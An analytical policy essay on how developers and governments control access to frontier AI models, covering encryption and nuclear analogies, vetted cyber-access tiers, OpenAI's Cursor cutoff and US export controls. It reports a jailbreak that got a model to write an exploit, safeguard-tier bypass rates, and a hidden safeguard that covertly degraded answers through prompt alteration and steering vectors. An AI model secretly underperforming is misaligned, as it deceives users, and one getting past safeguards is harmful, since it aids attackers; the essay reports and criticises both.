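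In the third market anyone can download the best model for free, but five companies own nearly all the computers that can run it, so people compete for chips, electricity and space in data centres. Howard feared that centralised control of models would lead to a return to feudalism, with computing power "owned by an elite few". Freely available weights could have the same result. The gap in computing power between countries is already large. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

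Free weights would still change the contest. A customer refused by one of the five owners could use the same model through the other four, whereas a customer refused by the maker of a closed model has to settle for a different one. To shut anyone out completely, the owners would have to act together or a government would have to direct them all. The contest would also look more like competition over oil or shipping than like espionage, partly because a stolen chip serves only whoever holds it, while a stolen file can serve thousands of people.

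### Encryption and nuclear weapons

In the early 1990s, United States export law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and American companies could generally sell encryption software abroad only if it used weak 40-bit keys. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, one with strong encryption for Americans and one with weak encryption for everyone else, much as AI companies now sell one model with two sets of safeguards.

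The restrictions failed in several ways. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover books. The same year, a researcher in France broke one of Netscape's 40-bit keys in eight days. Foreign companies sold the strong products that American ones could not, and American software makers lobbied for change. The government lifted most of the limits in January 2000. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the weak export-grade encryption.

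This history supports the claim that people who are shut out will copy or build what they want, but it gives much less reason to think the result is dangerous. The contest over encryption took place in courts, standards committees and sales offices, and ended when the government gave way.

The comparison also fails because frontier models differ from PGP in cost and use. An ordinary computer could run PGP, and a good programmer anywhere could write something similar from published mathematics. A frontier model takes billions of dollars to train and a rack of chips to run, so a government that restricts it can expect to hold back most imitators for longer. Encryption also mainly protects its user, whereas a model that finds software flaws can help an attacker as readily as a defender, so letting everyone have it carries a risk that PGP did not.

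Control worked better with nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, recognised five nuclear powers and asked every other member to give up such weapons. In return, the others were to get help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to pursue disarmament. International inspectors check that civilian material stays in civilian use. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built and joined the treaty in 1991.

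Exclusion did produce a contest. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and tested a bomb. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands and later sold the technology to other countries. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. But most countries that could have built a weapon chose not to, partly because they received something in exchange and partly because many had an ally's promise of protection. The fourth step of the argument is therefore too simple, because people who are shut out do not always look for another route, and what they get in return affects whether they do.

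AI developers and governments would find this bargain hard to copy. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make and which inspectors can weigh and seal. A model's weights are a file, which a thief can duplicate without removing the original. Howard objects to the word "proliferation" for this reason, and points out that people who copy software normally call it installing or sharing. He is right that software spreads easily, but a file that helped someone build a weapon would be dangerous whatever people called it. Chips are the part of AI most like uranium, because they are physical and few companies can make the best ones.

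Power-station fuel is also too weakly enriched for a bomb, so a country can have nuclear electricity without having a weapon. But the knowledge of software that makes a frontier model useful to a programmer also helps it break into networks, and developers rely on safeguards to keep the two uses apart. A country that accepted only the version with safeguards would give up some of the model's defensive value as well, which makes the exchange less attractive than the one it accepted for nuclear power.

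## When developers decide who may use a model

The company that builds a frontier model writes most of the terms of access itself and can change them at short notice, whereas governments negotiated the bargain over nuclear weapons and wrote it into a treaty. Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their terms at short notice in 2026. Their decisions included keeping dangerous abilities from strangers and keeping a product from a competitor. Outsiders may tolerate the first kind of decision but fight the second, and the companies' stated reasons do not always show which kind a decision is.

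### Project Glasswing

Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that, before Claude Mythos Preview launched, a misconfigured content management system exposed a blog post about it warning that such models would soon outpace defenders. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Instead, it would give organisations that maintain important software a defender-first window, a head start to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

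Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations it did not name. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Members were to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic committed to reporting publicly within 90 days.

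The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to let an ordinary user take complete control of a computer. The maintainers had fixed these specific flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

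On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes them as mostly providers of critical infrastructure, such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It declined to name the new organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access.

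In the same announcement, Anthropic said it was not selling the model to everyone because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards that were both strong and precise enough. A week later it put Fable 5 on general sale. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Axios (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026) that the company was being deliberately conservative, so its safeguards would also catch some legitimate security work. Anthropic had apparently decided not to wait for safeguards that were precise as well as strong.

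Partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that in October Anthropic raised its figure to at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds, not just serious ones, between April and July, plus 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. The figures come from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

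Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic's public dashboard covers only the open-source work, and in early November it showed 37,966 findings, many of them not yet reviewed by a person. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted only 217 marked as fixed. But KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that repairs Microsoft or Cisco make to their own products do not appear on the dashboard. The 217 understates how much partners have repaired, but no public evidence confirms the 129,000. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

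### Who can get Mythos now

Anthropic replaced the invited list with an application process on 6 October. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, and existing Glasswing members are moving to the highest. The table gives the rules from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
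|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Attacking systems with permission, and building tools to do so | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but demand is causing delays |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

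All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, a more capable successor to the model that about 50 organisations had in April. A freelance bug hunter with a paid plan and a passport can now apply to use it. It costs roughly a third of what those organisations were due to pay for the earlier model once their credits ran out.

Safeguards may still limit what the bug hunter could do with the model. Anthropic tested the tiers on a different model, Opus 5.5, using 50 tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark called CyScenarioBench. For a user outside the programme, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they still blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. Most of the added offensive ability therefore comes with Red Team Access, which individuals cannot join.

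Other people benefit from Mythos without using it directly. Since August, a product called Claude Security has run the model on a customer's own code and returned a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask it to write an attack. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that this is much less risky than letting someone prompt the model. Security companies can build similar products, but Anthropic must approve each one separately, and it does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. Its decisions therefore affect what those companies can sell as well as how they work.

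### OpenAI's identity checks

OpenAI had opened its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February, two months before Glasswing. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests and can help analyse a program without its source code, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. In all, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders* summarises the principle as replacing arbitrary gatekeeping with objective identity checks.

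The programme is now called Daybreak and has the Blue and Red tiers described earlier. OpenAI first gave access to a broad group and Anthropic to a short list, but by autumn their systems looked much alike. OpenAI also limited access to a short, unpublished list when it released the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. Security companies that want to build on Daybreak can register their interest, but OpenAI warns that this does not guarantee admission or a timetable.

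Axios called the two developers "kingmakers" because security companies now compete partly on which models they can get. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had it from the start, while smaller competitors did not. Anthropic had a plausible safety reason for choosing them, since so many organisations run their software, but the choice also gave them a commercial advantage. Axios adds that selective access lets the developers earn money from abilities they consider too dangerous to sell openly, at a time when both were considering going public.

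### No criteria and no appeal

Tanya Verma objects to this kind of selection in her essay *The Closing of the Frontier*. The developers had published no criteria for admission, and people they turned down had nowhere to appeal. She also considers a closed list wasteful. In a passage that cyanbane quotes in *The Frontier*, she writes that people have only begun to discover what they can build with powerful models. If so, a selection committee can't know whom to admit. cyanbane agrees with about 80% of Verma's argument but worries about companies releasing untested models to everyone on a whim.

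The usual reply is that a head start requires limiting access to a few organisations, because each new member might leak the model or misuse it. The benefits still reach people without access to Mythos. When OpenBSD's maintainers repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months of June, and a full application process in April would have used up part of the head start.

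That is a good reason to keep the list short, but not to leave it unexplained. Anthropic could have published a test in April, such as a minimum number of people that an attack on the applicant's software must threaten, and still have admitted only 50 organisations. It gave its estimate of 100 million in June, to describe partners it had already picked. The case for keeping the members' names secret is stronger, because a list would show thieves whose accounts to break into, but Anthropic had itself named the eleven most prominent members.

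Verma's first complaint is now partly out of date. Anthropic now states publicly what evidence it wants from each type of applicant. A small testing firm, for example, can qualify for consideration at the Red Team level if it has been registered for a year, employs two testers with recognised certificates, advertises its services publicly and can produce a recent report, contract or client reference. Meeting the criteria does not guarantee approval.

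Her second complaint still has merit. A rejected applicant may try again after seven days, but Anthropic also judges the new application. It also keeps the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. At OpenAI, support staff cannot overrule or explain a failed check. A person whose job depends on one of these models may lose access without learning enough to contest the decision.

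### Fable 5 and AI research

Fable 5 had visible safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and a hidden one for people trying to develop frontier language models. Anthropic disclosed the hidden safeguard in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model. *Anthropic apologized for secretly throttling Claude Fable 5* quotes the passage in which the company wrote that this safeguard "will not be visible to the user" and would limit the model's effectiveness.

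The system card listed three ways of doing this. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt before it reached the model. It could apply steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of weights. In each case Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. A researcher who got a poor answer could not have told whether the model was bad at the task or Anthropic had made it worse, and might have abandoned a sound idea as a result.

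AI researchers were furious. Jeremy Howard complained that Anthropic allowed itself to use its strongest model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. He had predicted a similar division in 2023. A few weeks later, Konwinski warned that a handful of companies were beginning to decide "which research paths are permissible".

Anthropic backed down within two days. "We made the wrong trade-off and we apologize," it told WIRED (*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). In a statement reposted by frb (*Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*), the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden one could be aimed more narrowly, would flag few harmless requests by mistake and was quicker to ship.

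Flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for the refusal. This change led to many more false alarms. One user who commented on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. Opus 4.8 did the work well enough that the user would not have noticed the switch without the message.

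Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the openness but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals. Anthropic's explanation had addressed the secrecy but not why outsiders should get less help with AI research than its own staff.

The rule may have a safety purpose, since a model that speeds up AI research could help a careless developer build something dangerous. But it also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and a user who is refused cannot tell which purpose it serves. One test is whether a developer would accept the rule for itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since proposed a rule that would pass this test. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) describes it as a law that would make every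 laboratory wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would go further and require the model to have been publicly available for at least 90 days first.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a program for writing software with AI that lets users choose among models from several developers. In June 2026, SpaceX, which by then also owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed to buy the company behind Cursor for $60 billion in shares, as Shah and Kalia reported. The purchase closed on 14 August, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). On 28 August, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it would wind down Cursor's contract. It proposed to end access on 12 November and to supply no new models in the meantime, so Cursor would not get Astra.

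In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it was cancelling Cursor's contract because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also mentioned a "new level of accountability" for how customers used Astra. The contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel only for a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days.

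A supplier may reasonably stop dealing with someone who has broken earlier agreements, but OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of any wrongdoing and even praised its team. Cursor's customers were writing the same kind of software before and after the sale, so only the owner had changed, and the new owner competes with OpenAI. OpenAI also sells Codex, a rival coding product, and the market research firm IDC (2026) judged that the withdrawal would strengthen it. OpenAI's reason may well be sincere, but this exclusion is based on who the customer is, whereas access under Glasswing and Daybreak depends at least partly on what the customer will do.

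Anthropic had done something similar in June 2025, when it restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, after news that OpenAI was going to buy the company. That purchase fell through. But Anthropic has not treated every competitor this way. Google, which builds the rival Gemini models, was a launch partner in Glasswing. Excluding it would have left a major browser and operating system without the same help.

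European law would have done little to help Cursor. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that the European Union's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who choose to leave a supplier, but not those the supplier cuts off.

### What competition limits

Cursor's users still had access to frontier AI. Grok 4.5, which Cursor and SpaceX's AI division had released together in July, was available on every Cursor plan, and developers who preferred OpenAI's models could use them through Codex. When several companies sell good general-purpose models, being refused by one is inconvenient but not disastrous. Anthropic's quick retreat over Fable 5 also suggests that a developer cannot ignore its customers, although Anthropic may have worried as much about its reputation among researchers as about losing sales.

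Competition also gives developers a reason to deny access to their models. Developers cut off Windsurf and Cursor because the new owner was a competitor. In *The Great Segmentation*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz sees the market dividing into camps as laboratories choose partners and drop rivals. He gives the example of Salesforce, which made Claude the default model in its customer-management software and in Slack.

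A customer does better if it has something the developer needs. IDC suggests that Anthropic treated Cursor more gently than Windsurf because it wanted to keep using SpaceX's computing power. IDC considers this plausible but has no direct evidence for it, though it fits Anthropic's search for spare data centres. A university or a small business has nothing comparable to offer.

Competition does least for people who want the unrestricted versions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all vet customers for advanced security work, and someone who fails one company's checks may well fail the others. A fourth developer could win those customers by selling what the other three withhold. This would weaken the three companies' control over access, but it would also defeat the purpose of the safeguards, so anyone who thinks the safeguards are necessary cannot rely on competition to keep the vetting fair.

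Access to Mythos widened quickly, from about 50 organisations in April to about 200 in June and open applications in October. Competition may have hastened this, since OpenAI was already admitting individuals. Anthropic credits its improved safeguards, and the sequence of events fits either explanation. Customers can go elsewhere for ordinary work, so "a few parties decide" overstates any one developer's power there, though it is close to accurate for the least restricted models. The US government is also one of those parties. It reviews every application for Specialized Access together with Anthropic, which it had ordered in June to cut off foreigners altogether.

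## When governments decide who may use a model

At the start of 2026, American AI companies largely decided for themselves who could use their models. By August the White House had a framework for examining the most capable models before release, and the largest developers had agreed to it. This roughly fits the third step of the argument, that the power to decide who may use a model attracts others who want that power, starting with governments. But a government may also step in because a technology is dangerous, whoever controls it. The order of events gives some evidence about which explanation applies here.

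### The Pentagon and the "supply chain risk" label

The first open dispute was over what a customer could do with a model it already had. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude without restriction for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", which effectively barred defence contractors from using its technology. The label is meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to spy on or sabotage military systems. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued, and O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the case was still in the federal courts in late June.

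This dispute fits the third step better than anything that came later. The Pentagon wanted the power to decide which uses of Claude were acceptable, which Anthropic had kept for itself. It was not trying to protect the public from the model. The dispute also began before Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview in April, so alarm about that model's hacking abilities cannot have started it.

### An order for early access

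White House officials turned to oversight after they learned what Mythos Preview could do. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in early May that officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their initial plans. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not have the power to block them. The Commerce Department also announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

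The White House invited AI executives to the signing of an AI executive order in late May and then abruptly postponed it, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and the version Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days.

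Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before any "trusted partners" get the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The public may wait longer than 30 days, since the partners get access first. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, and directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

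Trump's order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that he could not lawfully have created such a system by order without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. Ten days later, the Commerce Department identified an existing statute to rely on.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, after weeks of safety testing in which the US government took part. A person close to the company said the government had approved the release, the Miami Herald reported. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying it now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the less guarded version. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According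 to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had seen only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. It warned that recalling models on such grounds would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

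The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor and its main cloud provider. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's work and also found no risk beyond those posed by other public models. Officials may have had further evidence, but they have not published any.

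The stronger model, Mythos 5, came back first. On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use it, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Quartz (2026) reported that there were roughly 100 organisations. Restoring the stronger model first makes some sense if the worry was misuse, because a hundred known organisations are easier to watch than the general public. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the letter. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of attempts, but it also stopped harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

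### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence for exports that might reach a foreign military's intelligence service. The department can do this in a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation. The department has often sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

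The military-intelligence regulation applies to certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, yet Lutnick's letter covered foreigners from every country. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but it knows of no precedent for a worldwide ban on these grounds. The limits of export law may explain part of the letter's reach. Commerce can control what leaves the country and, under the "deemed export" rule, what technology foreigners receive inside it. It had no obvious power to stop Americans from using a model, so a ban on all foreigners was about as close as it could get to withdrawing a model entirely.

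Even that ban may have exceeded the Commerce Department's authority. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the weights or the code. The department had decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and in three earlier opinions it had treated the remote use of cloud software as outside export control. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's power to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

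Commerce's best reply is probably that foreign companies could use their access to distil the model. The Harvard essay compares this to reverse-engineering a finished program's source code, which is also possible, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs. The comparison is less convincing if distillation is cheap and recovers much of a model's ability, as American developers complain. No court had settled the question when Lutnick withdrew the controls, a week after a customer with employees in Canada sued.

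### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and released it to only about 20 customers. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the government had asked for the limited release and OpenAI had told officials who was taking part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was blunter in a memo to staff, writing that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (Park 2026, *The Federal Gate*). OpenAI did not name the customers. It planned to release the model generally within weeks and said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

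No law required OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight, and a request from the same administration was hard to refuse. Altman had also discussed the release with Lutnick two days before the announcement. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing companies one by one: "No law. No process. No oversight."

In mid-July CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported that the administration had gone further and was now dictating who could use new models. The report was reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Quartz added that developers would need approval from Gold Eagle before bringing partners into a launch. Gold Eagle was a new clearinghouse that Trump had ordered officials to create for finding and repairing software flaws. The White House denied that it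 approved releases and said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

Altman's memo makes the denial hard to accept for GPT-5.6. Later events suggest that CNBC's sources overstated how far government control would extend. Paying customers got GPT-6 Astra within days of its launch in September. In October, Anthropic opened applications for its security programme and described a joint review with the government only for the highest tier. Officials seem to have the most say over early access and the least restricted models, and much less over what ordinary customers can buy.

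### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework on 1 August and presented it three days later to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. They agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The White House has not published the framework, so outsiders do not know which models it covers, how capable a model must be to qualify or who the trusted partners are.

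More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the text in September. Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, reports their complaint that secrecy favours the largest developers, since officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions. A start-up cannot prepare for a test without knowing the pass mark. Officials have a fair reason to keep the hacking benchmark itself classified, because publishing it could show attackers what to look for and let developers train their models to the test. That reason does not apply to the procedure, the deadlines or how a company can apply to be a trusted partner.

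The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described partner status as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Companies now compete for the government's favour as they did for Anthropic's in the spring. In October, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, and asked whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

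A liberal think tank and one on the right have both reached the same view as Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). "Licensing" accurately describes the pressure on developers, who know that Commerce can send another letter. But an ordinary licence has published conditions, and an applicant who meets them can usually expect to get it. The big developers have all cooperated so far, so nobody knows what would happen to one that refused.

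### Securitisation

Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI calls this change securitisation, a term from security studies for recasting an issue as an existential threat, urgent enough to justify exceptional measures. A small circle then makes the decisions, with less debate and disclosure than normal politics requires. Hurel sees securitisation in the language governments use as well as in the June directive. Britain, for example, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the equivalent American body also turned towards national security. She accepts that frontier AI deserves attention from security officials, but objects that a few people now decide who may use it, on terms that nobody else can see.

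She expects three consequences, the first of which is fragmentation. Each developer has its own tiers, each government has its own way of demanding access, and they do not agree on what "access" means. Some security researchers do not know what kind of access a developer has given them or how far they may test a model. The EU's powers to examine models are written into a published law, but the American threshold is classified.

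Her second consequence, exclusion, falls mainly on people outside the United States. When Mythos 5 returned in June, only American organisations received it at first. Anthropic's foreign partners had to wait while the company negotiated with the government for them, although many of them also ran power, water or hospital systems. Hurel expects such treatment to push other countries towards their own models or Chinese ones.

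She considers capture the more serious danger, meaning that a government can shape what a company offers because the company negotiates alone and has no common standard to point to. In her words, "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded." Anthropic's behaviour partly supports her view. When the controls ended, it promised the government expanded early access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers and a significant amount of computing power. Some of this continued work that had begun nearly two years earlier. But Anthropic had also refused the Pentagon's demands and taken it to court, which a fully captured company would not have done.

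A shared standard would give developers a common position to defend, as Hurel hopes. But Commerce based its June letter on export law and national security, so the letter would probably have worked just as well against a company that followed such a standard.

### The argument over delay

Officials had good reason to be worried. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026), a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee, warns that new models can find unknown flaws, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with little human help. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at this work than all but the most skilled human experts. If the government sees such a model a few weeks early, it can start repairing its own systems before criminals have anything similar. It is less clear that the government needs 30 days of early access. Hurel asks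 whether a review needs that long or whether 30 days is only what the two sides could agree on, and the earlier proposals of 90 and 14 days suggest bargaining.

The developers have objected to particular decisions more than to government involvement itself. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute that requires a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. It said the June directive did not meet that standard. OpenAI complained that limited previews keep the best tools from defenders as well as everyone else, but it accepted one as the quickest route to a general release. Official approval may even help early partners and developers win government contracts.

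David Sacks, an ally of Trump and formerly his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, opposed the restrictions. Trump had promised a year earlier to win a global AI race by favouring innovation, and Sacks wrote that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Sacks called its performance concerning and added, "This is how you lose the AI race."

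Sacks is right that an American review does not slow a Chinese developer. In June Axios reported two evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American ones in cybersecurity. If so, withholding an American model would protect very little. But K3 did less well in the later British and American tests, so a short delay could still do some good.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025, argues that a government delay cuts into the short period in which a new model can earn back its cost before competitors match it. Roodman and Bye measured early price falls equal to about 30% a month, so a developer that waits an extra month while its competitors carry on could enter a market where the same ability sells for that much less.

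That is close to a worst case. If the government holds back every American developer for the same time, they lose less ground to one another, though they may still lose customers to Chinese companies. A review can also run alongside a developer's own safety tests. If the government had reviewed GPT-6 Astra during OpenAI's own delay, the review might not have held up the release any further. Uncertainty may hurt companies more than a fixed wait, because they can plan for a 30-day wait but not for a letter that arrives three days after a launch. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target."

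### Three bills in Congress

Congress could replace this improvised system with a law, but as of 4 December it had not passed one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three main proposals. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department could have models evaluated and block dangerous ones. States could keep stricter laws.

Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the lightest on developers in one respect, since its revised version contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. Trump's order states that it does not create this kind of licensing. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, has one Republican supporter. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended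 actions, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and developers will probably have released several more generations of models by then.

A statute would give developers written rules and firmer grounds for a legal challenge. It would also make the government's power permanent, and each bill gives that power to the department that sent the June letter, so the details of the procedure matter. A right to block a release does not settle who should get a model early, which is the decision companies have lobbied hardest to influence.

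### China's controls

China controls its own models more openly and for a different purpose. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow published rules on content. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, calls this a government veto over which AI products citizens can use and what content those products may produce.

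These rules mainly restrict what people in China can use and read. They do not cover research or services that a company offers only abroad, and in July they did not stop Moonshot from letting anyone in the world download K3. The American directive was aimed at foreigners, so a programmer in Canada could lose access to an American model and still download a Chinese one. The Chinese model would come from a company subject to Chinese censorship, though anyone with the weights can retrain it.

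The James Madison Institute warns that a White House with power over model releases could also demand changes to the models' outputs. The June and July interventions concerned hacking, but outsiders cannot check whether hacking remains the only subject because the framework is unpublished.

### Did developers bring this on themselves?

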